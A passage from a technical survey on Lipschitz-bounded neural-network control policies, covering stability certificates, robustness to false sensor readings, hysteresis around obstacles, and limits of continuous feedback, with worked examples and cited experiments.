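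An incremental version of the theorem compares two runs of the same loop instead of one run with zero. The constants b cancel, so the policy doesn't have to return 0 at 0. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) expresses this version as a matrix inequality built from a model of the plant and the network's Lipschitz bound. If the inequality has a solution, runs from different starting states converge. The size of the inequality depends on the plant and the width of the network's last layer but not on the network's depth, so once the Lipschitz bound has been computed, checking a deep policy takes no more computation than checking a shallow one.

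### An aircraft that needs a gain of 0.03

Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, tested how much the small-gain condition reduces performance. They used a linear model of an aircraft's up-and-down motion, based on a NASA research model, with one action every 0.05 seconds. The aircraft is stable by itself and has a gain of 30.8, so the condition requires the policy's gain to stay below 1/30.8, or about 0.032.

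The policy had two hidden layers of 32 units and therefore three weight matrices. Takase and colleagues used spectral normalization to scale each matrix to a norm of 0.31 throughout training with PPO. The product of the three norms is 0.030, and multiplying it by 30.8 gives 0.92, just under the limit.

The loop was guaranteed to be stable, but the controller's learning curve stayed below that of plain PPO, and Takase and colleagues call its performance insufficient. If the observation changes by one unit, the policy changes the action by at most 0.03, so the aircraft flies almost as it would with no controller. The guarantee against false observations is still weak, because putting 0.92 into the formula above allows the state to have up to 11 times the energy of the observation error.

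Some of the loss comes from spectral normalization rather than the condition, because it tends to produce networks much flatter than their bound allows (section 2). A Cayley or Sandwich network with L = 0.03 would come closer to its bound, but no policy with that bound can react strongly.

### Plants that are unstable by themselves

The same researchers could not use the small-gain condition for their second plant, an inverted pendulum linearised around its upright position. Without control, the pendulum in the linear model falls for ever, so even a tiny push produces a state signal with infinite energy, and the plant therefore has no finite gain.

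An upper bound on a policy's Lipschitz constant L cannot guarantee stability by itself. The policy that always returns 0 has Lipschitz constant 0, so it satisfies every such bound, but the pendulum falls under it. Stabilizing an unstable plant requires a policy that reacts strongly enough, which sets a lower limit on the policy's steepness.

A one-dimensional plant shows how this changes the value of smoothness. Let

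x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t,

so that the state grows by half at every step without control. With the policy u = −k(x + v), where v is an observation error of size at most ε, the next state is (1.5 − k)x − kv. The loop is stable if 1.5 − k lies between −1 and 1, which means that k must lie between 0.5 and 2.5. The largest state error that an attacker can sustain is

kε / (1 − |1.5 − k|).

| k | First change in the action | Largest sustained state error |
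|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6ε | 6ε |
| 1.0 | 1.0ε | 2ε |
| 1.5 | 1.5ε | 1.5ε |
| 2.0 | 2.0ε | 4ε |
| 2.4 | 2.4ε | 24ε |

The policy with k = 0.6 has the smallest Lipschitz constant in the table, and a false observation changes its action least at first. But it corrects the state so weakly that the plant's growth nearly cancels the correction, and a constant observation error pushes the state out to 6ε. Holding it there takes an action of 3ε. With k = 1.5, the same error pushes the state only to 1.5ε, and holding it there takes an action of 0.75ε.

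No other policy can guarantee a bound below 1.5ε either. If the observation is 0, the state may be ε or −ε, and whatever the action, at least one of the two possible next states is 1.5ε or more away from zero.

A Lipschitz bound of 0.5 or lower makes this plant impossible to stabilize, because the state never shrinks. Between 0.5 and 1.5, raising k both speeds up correction and improves resistance to false observations. A smaller constant helps in the way the cart in section 1 suggests only when k is above 1.5.

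### Certifying a region of attraction

The second method of Takase and colleagues also works for the pendulum. It certifies a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the system settles at its target, rather than proving stability from every starting state.

For many policies, only a local guarantee is possible. Suppose the policy for the plant above is u = −1.5 tanh(x). Near zero it acts like −1.5x, which is ideal, but the size of its action never exceeds 1.5. At x = 3 the state would grow by 1.5 per step without control, so the action can no longer bring it back. The exact region of attraction is |x| < 2.98.

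Halving the weight inside the tanh and doubling the one outside gives u = −3 tanh(0.5x). The slope at zero and the Lipschitz constant are still 1.5, but the region doubles to |x| < 5.97. The method of Takase and colleagues, which normalizes the hidden layers and leaves the output layer free, has the same effect.

Normalizing only the hidden layers proves nothing about stability, so the proof comes after training:

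1. Choose a range from −μ to μ for the inputs of the first hidden layer's activations.
2. On this range, limit how far the activation departs from a straight line. For tanh with μ = 0.5, the output always lies between 0.92 and 1 times the input. With no limit on the input, the factor could be anything between 0 and 1.
3. Work out the corresponding ranges for the later layers.
4. Search for a matrix P such that the quantity xᵀPx, a kind of squared distance from the target, shrinks at every step for every behaviour of the activations within those limits.
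5. Require that the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 contains only states that keep the first layer's inputs within the chosen range.

If the search succeeds, a state that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it and converges to the target. Steps 4 and 5 are matrix inequalities, which standard software can solve. The technique comes from earlier work by others, and Takase and colleagues contribute a way to train networks for which it succeeds over a larger region.

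Smaller hidden weights keep units within ±0.5 over a wider range of states. A unit with an input weight of 3.4 leaves ±0.5 once the state reaches 0.15, while a unit with a weight of 0.5 stays inside until the state reaches 1. Small weights in the second layer also keep its inputs small, so its activations stay close to linear and the inequalities are easier to satisfy.

The table gives the spectral norms of the trained matrices. Their product is a Lipschitz bound for the policy.

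| Plant | Training | Hidden 1 | Hidden 2 | Output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | PPO | 9.60 | 9.36 | 2.41 | 217 |
| Aircraft | All layers normalized | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.030 |
| Aircraft | Hidden layers normalized | 1.00 | 1.00 | 24.00 | 24 |
| Pendulum | PPO | 3.42 | 4.20 | 1.17 | 16.8 |
| Pendulum | Hidden layers normalized to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.84 | 1.7 |
| Pendulum | Hidden layers normalized to 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 1.9 |
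| Pendulum | Hidden layers normalized to 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 2.5 |

On the aircraft, the policy with normalized hidden layers performed about as well as plain PPO and had a larger certified region. Its Lipschitz bound of 24 is 739 times too high for the small-gain theorem, but the matrix inequalities still prove local stability because they use the plant's full model, including the direction in which each action moves the state. On the pendulum, the certified region was also larger than plain PPO's, and smaller hidden norms enlarged it further. Training compensated for the smaller hidden weights with a larger output weight, as in the tanh example, and the trained policies moved the pendulum almost identically. Larger hidden norms made learning faster.

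Takase and colleagues trained with three random seeds but show the certified regions only for the first. The certificates apply only to the linear models. A real pendulum differs more from its linear model the further it leans, so an engineer would still have to account for this difference. The inequalities also assume that the policy observes the true state. Convergence at a steady rate tolerates some observation error, but the paper doesn't calculate how much.

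*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) gives matrix inequalities that prove convergence from every starting state of a linear plant. The network defines its hidden values through an equation instead of a sequence of layers, and it has no bias terms b. Its action also includes a linear function of the measurement, so the action can keep growing with the state, which an unstable linear plant requires. A real motor has a maximum torque, so on an unstable machine such a global certificate holds only until the motor reaches that limit. The inequalities are easy to solve for a given controller, but choosing the controller and its proof together is a non-convex problem, as it usually is for nonlinear controllers.

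### Copying an expert that already stabilises the system

A stability guarantee can also come from copying a controller that is known to work. In *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) train a policy to copy an optimal expert's recorded actions while keeping the policy's Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit L. They prove that the copy is stable if it is close enough to the expert.

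The argument takes three steps. Suppose that under the expert the state's distance from the target shrinks by at least a factor ρ < 1 at every step. The copy differs from the expert by at most some error m at any true state, and an observation error of size ε changes its action by at most Lε more. If one unit of action moves the next state by at most B, then

‖x_{t+1}‖ ≤ ρ‖x_t‖ + B(Lε + m).

A state that starts within distance r of the target therefore stays within r if B(Lε + m) ≤ (1 − ρ)r. Over time it ends up within B(Lε + m)/(1 − ρ) of the target.

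For the plant x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t, the expert u = −1.5x has ρ = 0, and B = 1. A perfect copy has L = 1.5 and m = 0, so the state ends up within 1.5ε, and this bound is exact. If the designer limits L to 0.6, the best copy is u = −0.6x, which differs from the expert by up to 0.9r when |x| ≤ r. The condition becomes 0.6ε + 0.9r ≤ r, or r ≥ 6ε, which is also exact. The difference from the expert uses 0.9r of the allowance, which leaves only 0.1r for the false observations.

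The Lipschitz limit also helps to control m at states missing from the recordings. If every state in the region lies within a distance d of a recorded one, m is at most the largest training error plus (L + L*)d, where L* is the expert's Lipschitz constant. However, with four state variables, covering a region of radius 2 at d = 0.1 takes at least 160,000 recorded states, and this number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

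Al Makdah and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that has to follow a path. The expert's Lipschitz constant is 0.51. With its constant limited to 1, the copy matched the expert exactly, but its tracking got worse when the researchers added observation errors of up to 0.5. With a limit of 0.1, the copy tracked poorly, but the errors hardly affected it. A wheeled robot whose expert has a constant of 16.65 showed the same pattern with limits of 50 and 0.5. The researchers conclude that improving performance under true observations reduces robustness.

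That conclusion depends on the plant. Neither vehicle runs away when the controller is weak, so a flat policy is slow but safe. On the plant whose state grows by half at each step, increasing k up to 1.5 makes the policy both faster and safer.

The vehicle also fails to meet the conditions of the stability theorem. These imply that the Euclidean distance to the target state shrinks at every step under the expert, which is impossible for a vehicle with inertia. If the vehicle is 1 unit off its path and moving outwards at 0.5 units per second, it is 1.05 units off after one step of 0.1 seconds. An expert with a constant of 0.51 can slow it to 0.44 units per second at best, so the length of the state vector rises from 1.12 to about 1.14. The idea of the proof still works if the engineer measures distance by xᵀPx, as in the previous method, with a matrix P that weighs position and velocity suitably,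 but the published constants guarantee nothing for the paper's own first example.

### Small gain around a stabilised plant

In what roboticists call residual reinforcement learning, a network adds its own action to that of a known controller. If that controller already stabilises the plant, the small-gain theorem applies to the plant and controller combined.

With the controller −1.5x, the unstable plant becomes x_{t+1} = q_t, where q_t is the action that the network adds. The gain from q_t to the state is 1, so the loop is stable for any network with L < 1 that returns 0 at 0. The total slope of the action can then be anything between −2.5 and −0.5, which is the entire stable range. A poor starting controller leaves the network much less freedom. With −0.6x, the gain is 10 and the same guarantee requires L < 0.1.

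Zhou, Pereida and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation*, apply this condition to a network that keeps learning while the robot moves. An engineer designs the main controller for a simple reference model of how the robot should respond to commands, and the network adjusts each command so that the real robot responds like the model. The network's weights change at every time step, so a check after training could not certify it. Zhou and colleagues build the network from orthogonal layers and an activation that sorts its inputs, which fixes its Lipschitz constant L whatever the weights are. They prove that the adjusted robot is stable if L < 1/Γ, where Γ is the gain of the robot without the network.

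In simulation, Γ was at most 1.12 and L was set to 0.89. An ordinary network needed a carefully chosen learning rate, and higher rates could make the system unstable. The Lipschitz network stayed stable at every rate, and its error leveled off at a low value as the rate rose.

They also flew a quadrotor that balanced a pendulum on top. The main controller could not keep the system stable without the network, but with it the drone hovered with an average position error of 8 cm and the pendulum stayed within about 2 cm of upright.

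The theorem does not fully cover these flights. Zhou and colleagues estimated the drone's gain as 0.68 from its response to a set of sine-wave commands, but the largest ratio found in tests is only a lower limit on the true gain. They set L to 0.8, so the proof holds as long as the true gain is below 1.25. That limit is well above the estimate, though the true gain could still exceed it. The theorem also covers only the drone with its network. The main controller closes a second loop around them through the pendulum, and Zhou and colleagues leave the effect of adaptation errors on that loop to future work.

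### A network that reacts only to surprises

A network that reads the measurements directly creates a feedback loop, because its actions change the next measurement. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that avoids most of this feedback. The controller contains a model of the plant that predicts each measurement, and the network receives only the surprise, the difference between the measurement and the prediction. The network's action is added to that of a known stabilising controller.

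The idea comes from 1970s linear control theory, where engineers call the added component the Youla parameter. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) traces the first version for nonlinear systems to 1982.

The unstable plant shows the advantage. Suppose the controller observes y_t = x_t + v_t and predicts the next observation as 1.5y_t + u_t. If the model is exact and nobody pushes the plant, the surprise is

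v_{t+1} − 1.5v_t.

The network's action no longer appears because the prediction already includes it. This leaves no loop through the network, so the system is stable for any finite L. With the known controller −1.5y and a memoryless network, the largest state error is (1.5 + 2.5L)ε. The table compares this with a network that reads the observation directly, for which the largest error is (1.5 + L)ε/(1 − L).

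| L of the network | Reads the observation | Reads the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5ε | 1.5ε |
| 0.5 | 4ε | 2.75ε |
| 0.9 | 24ε | 3.75ε |
| 2 | no guarantee | 6.5ε |

The Lipschitz bound still matters for false observations, even where stability no longer depends on it. A network with L = 1,000 leaves the loop stable, but a small sensor error ε can cause a state error of 2,501.5ε.

If the model is wrong, some feedback through the network returns. Suppose the real plant grows by a factor of 1.6 while the model assumes 1.5. The surprise then includes a 0.1x_t term, and the loop is stable if L < 9. For a network that reads the observation directly, the limit on L is 0.9.

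For linear plants, and for nonlinear plants whose state the controller measures exactly, Barbara and colleagues prove that the method can represent every controller under which the loop forgets its starting state and responds smoothly to disturbances. For nonlinear plants with imperfect measurements and unknown disturbances, they give a counterexample in which the loop does not forget its starting state. The plant is x_{t+1} = 0.5|x_t| + u_t + w_t, with a constant disturbance w = 2, and the network returns the smaller of 0 and 2.5 − 5 × the surprise. The system settles at about −1.4 from one starting state, but cycles for ever through roughly −9.3, 6.3 and −0.9 from another. The state remains within limits that depend on the size of the disturbance, but two almost identical situations can lead to very different behaviour.

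Their experiments use recurrent equilibrium networks, which have built-in Lipschitz bounds (section 2). In one test with a linear plant, the networks that read the measurements directly looked stable over the 100 seconds used in training, but some became unstable in longer runs. A good return over a training episode is therefore weak evidence of stability. The networks that read surprises remained stable throughout.

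Another test used a cart that balances a 10-metre pole whose mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, while the known controller was designed for 0.2 kg. Because the model was deliberately wrong, Barbara and colleagues chose the Lipschitz bounds from an incremental small-gain condition. They also filtered the network's input so that the network could react strongly to rapid changes and only weakly to slow ones. The permitted bound was 1.7 for the network that reads surprises and 0.15 for the one that reads measurements. The two filters have the same shape but different scales, and with these scales included, the first network may react about 227 times as strongly as the second at any frequency. The first network came close to the best possible performance across the whole range of masses. The second was also stable but performed far worse. An unconstrained recurrent network performed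 well for most masses but became unstable when the pole was light.

*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* applies the same design to a racing drone. A standard flight controller keeps the drone stable, a simulation inside the controller predicts the next state, and a recurrent equilibrium network turns the prediction error into an additional acceleration. The stability argument is complete only if the simulation matches the drone. Otherwise the network needs a sufficiently small Lipschitz bound, and the paper refers to other work for how to choose it.

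Choosing the Lipschitz bound requires a limit on how strongly the network's added action can affect the surprise, and that limit depends on how wrong the model can be. Barbara and colleagues could calculate it for a linear cart and pole, but they leave tight estimates for robots with many joints and contacts to future work.

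## When the safe action changes abruptly

Most of the guarantees so far improve as the Lipschitz constant falls, but some tasks demand a high one. A robot that has to act differently in two nearly identical situations needs a policy that changes quickly between them. If two states lie a distance d apart and their correct actions differ by Δ, any policy that gets both right has a Lipschitz constant of at least

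Δ / d.

If two states 0.1 apart need full torque in opposite directions, +1 and −1, the policy needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 20. A network built to keep its constant at or below 10 can't represent that policy. If the task tolerates an error of 0.25 in each torque, the two actions only have to differ by 1.5, and the required constant falls to 15.

False observations raise the Lipschitz constant the policy needs. To return the correct action at both states for every error up to ε, the policy must keep the same action over all observations within ε of each state. The action must then change over the remaining distance d − 2ε, so the Lipschitz constant must be at least Δ/(d − 2ε). With ε = 0.03, the minimum in the example rises from 20 to 2/0.04 = 50. The more robust policy has the larger global constant because it is flat around each state and steep in between. Bounds that vary with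 the state (section 9) describe such a policy better than a single number.

A learned policy can be sharp even when the task doesn't require it. On the tracking task of section 3, agents learned to act like a switch although the ideal policy was a straight line with slope 1.

### Braking for a wall

A car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². With full braking it stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. Its distance sensor can be wrong by up to 1 m in either direction.

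One safe policy brakes fully as soon as the reading falls to 26 m, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the reading is 1 m too high, the brakes come on at a true distance of 25 m and the car stops just at the wall. After that, every possible reading is below 26 m, so no later error can release the brakes. Between 25 and 27 m, false readings can switch the brakes on and off, which is unpleasant but not dangerous.

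The extra metre is what makes the policy safe. With the trigger at 25 m, the same sensor error delays braking until the car is 24 m away, and it hits the wall at 4 m/s. (A real car also needs an allowance for the time between readings, since at 20 m/s it travels another metre in 0.05 s.)

A smoother policy increases the braking gradually as the reading falls, say by 2 m/s² per metre, so it takes 4 m to go from no braking to full braking. Starting at 30 m is safe, because the car then brakes fully from 26 m, like the sharp policy. The ramp can start later than that because the car already loses speed on it. The average braking over those 4 m is half the maximum, which slows the car as much as 2 m of full braking, so the ramp can start as late as 28 m. For a ramp of slope L that reaches full braking, the latest safe start is a reading of 26 + 4/L metres.

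| Slope (m/s² per metre) | Largest change in braking from a 1 m error | Latest safe start of braking |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp trigger | 8 m/s² | 26 m |
| 8 | 8 m/s² | 26.5 m |
| 2 | 2 m/s² | 28 m |
| 1 | 1 m/s² | 30 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 m/s² | 34 m |
| 0.16 | 0.16 m/s² | 51 m |

A smoother policy has to start braking farther from the wall, and it is dangerous if the designer doesn't allow for that. If the ramp of slope 2 starts at 26 m, where the sharp trigger was safe, the car can hit the wall at 5.7 m/s. There may also be too little room to start braking earlier. If a bend hides the wall until the car is 27 m away, the sharp trigger and the ramp of slope 2 still stop the car in time. In the worst case, the car hits the wall at 2 m/s with the ramp of slope 1 and at 4.2 m/s with the ramp of slope 0.5.

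### An obstacle dead ahead

Braking too early is always safe in this example, so the designer can move the switch to braking farther from the danger. Steering around an obstacle is harder because the vehicle can pass on either side, and the policy has to switch from one side to the other somewhere.

A vehicle moves forward at 1 m/s and can move sideways at up to 1 m/s. It is 2 m from an obstacle 1 m wide, centred on the road. The policy observes the vehicle's sideways position y, measured from the centreline, and steers left when the vehicle is to the left of the centreline and right when it is to the right. If the policy is continuous, it must return 0 at the centreline, where the vehicle then drives straight into the obstacle.

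This argument also works if the policy changes its steering as the obstacle gets closer. With a Lipschitz policy, the vehicle's final position depends continuously on its starting position. Vehicles that start far to either side end up on that side, so some starting position in between leads to the middle of the obstacle.

With exact measurements, the strip of starting positions that lead to a crash can be extremely thin. The distance between two vehicles following the same policy grows by a factor of at most e^(LT) in T seconds, where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant in m/s per metre. To pass an obstacle on opposite sides, they must end up at least 1 m apart, so if they have 2 seconds to steer, the strip is at least e^(−2L) metres wide. This minimum is 1.8 cm for L = 2 and about 2 nanometres for L = 10.

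More time makes the strip thinner but never removes it. *Buridan's Principle* (2016) states the general rule that if a process's outcome depends continuously on its input, and the input can take a continuous range of values, the process cannot always reach a yes-or-no decision within a fixed time.

False observations widen the strip enough to matter. Suppose the reading of y can be wrong by up to 10 cm. Whenever the vehicle is within 10 cm of the centreline, an attacker can report that it is exactly on the line, and the policy u = 2y, cut off at ±1, then drives straight on. Every start within 10.7 cm of the centreline can end in a crash. The step policy always steers at full speed away from the centreline. By reporting the wrong side, an attacker can make the vehicle steer back across the centreline repeatedly, so every start within 10 cm can end in a crash. Infinite steepness therefore narrows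 the strip by only 0.7 cm on each side.

Random errors weaken the step policy too. If the error is spread evenly between −ε and ε, a vehicle at position y steers left with probability (1 + y/ε)/2. Its average sideways speed is y/ε, the same as under a ramp with slope 1/ε. Noise of 10 cm therefore turns the step into a ramp of slope 10 on average.

de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, observed this failure in trained agents. Their vehicle moves in the same way, and an agent trained with DQN learned to steer left for positive y and right for negative y. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, the vehicle passed the obstacle from starts at 0.15 and −0.15 but crashed from a start at 0. They also trained a PPO agent to move a point around a circle to a target. It learned to go clockwise from one half and counterclockwise from the other. With the same noise,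 a point that started exactly opposite the target was still stuck there after four seconds.

### What continuous feedback cannot do

The obstacle example is a special case of older results in control theory. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates the problem with a dog that wants to reach a cat behind a wall and at some point has to make a discontinuous choice between left and right. The proof uses a theorem of Milnor's to show that if a continuous policy steers a system to a target, the set of starting states from which it succeeds must be a smoothly deformed copy of ordinary space, with no holes. An obstacle leaves a hole in the plane, so the set can't include every free position. Raising L doesn't help, because the result applies to every continuous policy.

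Some systems have the same problem without any visible obstacle. Sontag's example is a shopping cart, which can roll forwards and turn but can't slide sideways. To reach a spot directly beside it, the cart has to turn one way or the other first. By Brockett's theorem, a continuous policy can stabilise a system only if the small motions available near the target include every direction. A cart that points almost forwards can't move purely sideways, so it fails this condition. Parking a wheeled robot at an exact position and angle therefore requires a discontinuous policy, or one that changes with time or uses memory.

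A continuous policy can also stabilize a system that no Lipschitz policy can. In Sontag's example, the state x changes at the rate x + u³. The policy u = −∛(2x) makes this rate −x, so the state settles at the target, 0. But the cube root is infinitely steep at 0, so this policy is not Lipschitz. If a policy returns 0 at the target and has Lipschitz constant L, its cubed action is at most L³|x|³, which is smaller than |x| whenever 0 < |x| < L^(−3/2). Inside that range the state moves away from the target. The range extends to 0.125 for L = 4 and to 0.032 for L = 10, so a policy with a larger L can bring the state closer to the target but still cannot make it settle there.

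Sontag shows that allowing jumps also has a weakness. An attacker who always reports the wrong side can hold the system at the jump, as in the obstacle example, whereas under a continuous policy a small measurement error changes the action only a little and the system still approaches its target.

If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as forces and torques usually do, then whenever a discontinuous policy tolerates small measurement errors, some continuous policy does too. Sontag derives this from a theorem on when error-tolerant policies exist. The result applies to policies that use only the current reading and may update it arbitrarily often. It concerns arbitrarily small errors, so it doesn't show which policy tolerates the largest ones.

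*Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) cites a related result for vehicles among obstacles. Under any continuous policy, there are starting positions from which an attacker can keep the vehicle from reaching its target with arbitrarily small disturbances to its motion. Those positions may form a set as thin as a line.

### Remembering which side was chosen

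Memory removes the conflict because the policy doesn't have to choose again at every reading. The simplest version is hysteresis, in which the controller stores its current choice, left or right, and changes it only on strong evidence.

For the vehicle with a 10 cm sensor error, the controller can keep steering left until the reading is more than 15 cm to the right of the centreline, and keep steering right until the reading is more than 15 cm to the left. A vehicle steering left then switches only if its true position is more than 5 cm to the right. After switching, it moves further right, and it would have to be more than 5 cm to the left to switch back, so the controller switches at most once. With 2 seconds to go, the vehicle clears the obstacle from every starting position.

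The overlap between the two regions, 30 cm here, must be wider than 2ε. De Priester and colleagues require only that it be wider than the noise, which is too weak if an attacker can choose an error in either direction. With an overlap of 0.11 and errors of up to 0.1, an attacker could alternate readings of −0.1 and 0.1 for a vehicle on the centreline and flip its choice every time.

Their algorithm, HyRL, adds hysteresis to a trained agent:

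1. Train a policy as usual and find the critical points, where trajectories from neighbouring states go in opposite directions.
2. Split the states into two regions at the critical points.
3. Simulate the system backwards in time from near the critical points, and extend each region by the states this reaches on the other side. The two regions now overlap.
4. Continue training the agent separately on each region, which yields two policies.
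5. Run one of the policies and switch to the other only when the system leaves the first one's region.

On the circle, the backward simulation covered 0.5 seconds and gave an overlap of 0.82 radians, much more than twice the noise of 0.1. With HyRL, the point reached the target from all five tested starts, including the one where PPO got stuck. On the obstacle task, the vehicle no longer crashed, but the paper's tests show only that the overlap is at least 0.11, so a deliberate attacker might still be able to defeat HyRL there.

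With hysteresis, neither of the two policies has to learn the jump, so neither needs a steep network. In the vehicle example, each policy is a constant. But the combined controller's action has no Lipschitz bound, because a small change in one reading can make it switch from full left to full right. Even though this controller avoids every crash, the certificate of section 5 would be useless for it.

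Berkane and colleagues design such a controller by hand and prove that it brings the vehicle to the target from every free starting position without touching an obstacle, for any number of separate elliptical obstacles in two or more dimensions. No continuous policy without memory can do this. The controller stores one of three modes. In the first, the vehicle heads straight for the target. In the other two, it slides around the nearest obstacle towards one of two auxiliary points. Overlapping regions prevent rapid switching between the modes. Berkane and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation, on a point whose velocity the controller sets directly.

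Sontag describes an even simpler kind of memory, in which the controller holds each action for a minimum time before it reads the sensor again. By then the system has moved far enough that a small sensor error can't make it appear to be on the wrong side. The tolerable error grows in proportion to the time between readings, but the system becomes unstable if that time is too long.

A designer can sometimes avoid the choice. In the vehicle example, a policy that always steers left clears the obstacle within 2 seconds from any starting position up to 1.5 m to the right. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, so no false observation can affect it. But a vehicle further to the right would crash, so the policy works only if the road is narrow enough or the obstacle far enough away.

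### Two states that share no safe action

Some situations are unsafe for every policy that receives only the current observation. Suppose two states are at most 2ε apart and no action is safe in both. The point halfway between them lies within ε of each, so an attacker can show the policy that point in either state. A deterministic policy, whether smooth or abrupt, then returns the same action in both states, and that action is unsafe in at least one of them. A policy that chooses at random still fails at least half the time in one of the states, because its probabilities of acting safely in the two add up to at most 1.

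The vehicle reaches such a situation when it is 0.45 seconds from the obstacle. If it is 5 cm to the left of the centreline, it can just clear the obstacle on the left but can't get past on the right. If it is 5 cm to the right, the reverse is true. These states are 10 cm apart, and errors of 10 cm can make any two states up to 20 cm apart look the same.

One second before the obstacle, both directions are still safe from either position, so the designer must make sure the vehicle commits early enough. At T seconds before the obstacle, steering left is safe if the vehicle is no more than T − 0.5 metres to the right of the centreline, and steering right is safe if it is no more than T − 0.5 metres to the left. The two regions overlap by 2T − 1 metres. Hysteresis needs an overlap wider than 2ε, or 20 cm, so the vehicle must choose a direction more than 0.6 seconds before the obstacle. If it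 can also stop in time, stopping is safe from all these states, which removes the conflict but requires room to brake.

Memory helps only if earlier readings distinguish the two states, and with a constant sensor error they may not. Suppose a robot must pass through a doorway that leaves 5 cm of clearance on each side, and its position sensor has a constant 10 cm error, either to the left or to the right. Two runs with opposite errors and true positions 20 cm apart produce exactly the same readings, so no controller can tell them apart, however much history it stores. The robot needs another sensor, such as one that detects contact with the frame, or it has to stay out of the doorway.

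### The cost of smoothness on a pendulum

The pendulum experiment of Barbara and colleagues shows how much return a policy loses when it must act smoothly on a task whose best policy changes action abruptly. A Sandwich network with L = 4 learned to push in similar regions to the plain network, but its actions changed more gradually between those regions.

The plain policy scored −153 and the bounded policy −157, a loss of less than 3%. In the test trajectories, both swung the pendulum up in much the same way when the measurements were exact. But the bounded policy withstood the 0.1-second delay and the attack of size 0.11 that defeated the plain policy, as described in section 5.

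The attack was stronger in one respect than the same researchers' attack on Pong. Their pendulum simulator is differentiable, so they could compute how each false observation affects the total reward, instead of looking for the largest change in the action at each step. They optimised the attack over four windows of 50 time steps with gradient descent, which may still miss the worst attack.

Robustness fell steadily as the bound L rose. The results are averages over 10 training runs per setting and 1,024 random starting states. All the policies reached roughly the same final reward except those with L = 3, which controlled the pendulum worse. Barbara and colleagues suggest that a network this smooth can't represent any good policy, since the best one is sharp. Training may also be part of the reason, because they tuned the training settings for the plain network and reused them for all the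 bounded ones. A network with L = 3 might do better with its own settings.

The abrupt choice remains despite the small loss at L = 4. A pendulum that turns a full circle returns to the same position, so its set of states has a hole in the sense of Milnor's theorem, and no continuous policy can swing it up from every state. But the failing states can form such a thin set that they barely affect an average over random starts.

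The way the software encodes the angle can also cause a jump. If the network receives the angle from upright as a number between −π and π, a pendulum hanging straight down is at both ends of the range. Two almost identical positions on either side of the bottom then produce observations nearly 6.3 apart, so a network with L = 4 can apply opposite torques there without breaking its bound, and a tiny sensor error can reverse the torque. Supplying the sine and cosine of the angle instead removes this jump.

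### Copying an expert with a smooth policy

Demonstrations often contain abrupt choices. If half of the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a deterministic policy trained to minimise squared error learns to go straight ahead, the average of the two. A policy that outputs a probability distribution over actions can represent both choices, but it may alternate between them if it samples a new action at every step.

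*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) argues that memory solves this problem too. If every demonstration is smooth and the learner receives at least as much history as the demonstrators used, a perfectly trained policy can't produce a jagged trajectory, because such trajectories have zero probability in the data. The paper leaves the effect of learning errors to future work.

Even an expert who never acts abruptly can be hard for a smooth policy to copy. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct tasks on which every smooth deterministic copy can fail badly, even though the expert and the physics are smooth and the system is stable both with the expert and without any control. The learner has recordings of the expert but doesn't know the physics and can't practise. Over H steps, the copy's error in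 operation is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the expert's recordings, up to a cap. For H = 100, 1.05^H is about 131.

A version of their two-variable example shows the mechanism. The learner faces one of two systems and doesn't know which:

- System A: x′ = 1.2x + 0.3y + u₁ and y′ = −0.3x + 0.6y + u₂
- System B: x′ = −0.95x + 0.3y + u₁ and y′ = 0.6y + u₂

Here x′ and y′ are the next values of x and y. In every recording that starts with x = 0, x stays at 0, and the expert plays u₁ = −0.3y and u₂ = 0 in both systems. These recordings therefore don't show which system produced them, or how the expert would react if x were not 0.

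A smooth copy behaves almost like a straight line near zero, so it outputs u₁ = ax − 0.3y for some number a. The next x is then (1.2 + a)x in system A and (−0.95 + a)x in system B. To stop x from growing, a must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 for A and between −0.05 and 1.95 for B, and no value satisfies both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes x grow by 7.5% per step in either system, so a small learning error becomes about 1,400 times larger after 100 steps. Without control, system A is stable only because y pushes x back. The copy cancels that push, as the expert does, but doesn't supply the expert's correction in its place.

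Simchowitz and colleagues describe several solutions, one of which again uses time or memory. In this example, a policy can alternate between a = −1.2 and a = 0.95. One value sends x to 0 in a single step in system A and the other does so in system B, so x reaches 0 within two steps and never exceeds 2.15 times its starting value. The slope in x never exceeds 1.2. If the reading of x is wrong by up to ε at every step, x still stays within about 3.5ε of 0 once the first errors have died away. The other solutions are to choose between the two reactions at random, or to use a function that changes its reaction more and more often as x approaches 0.

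The theorem requires a limit on the policy's curvature as well as a Lipschitz bound. A ReLU network has corners where the curvature is undefined, so the theorem doesn't formally cover it. The cap on the guaranteed error is lower for steeper or more curved policies. For a fixed curvature limit, doubling the Lipschitz bound L reduces the cap to a quarter.

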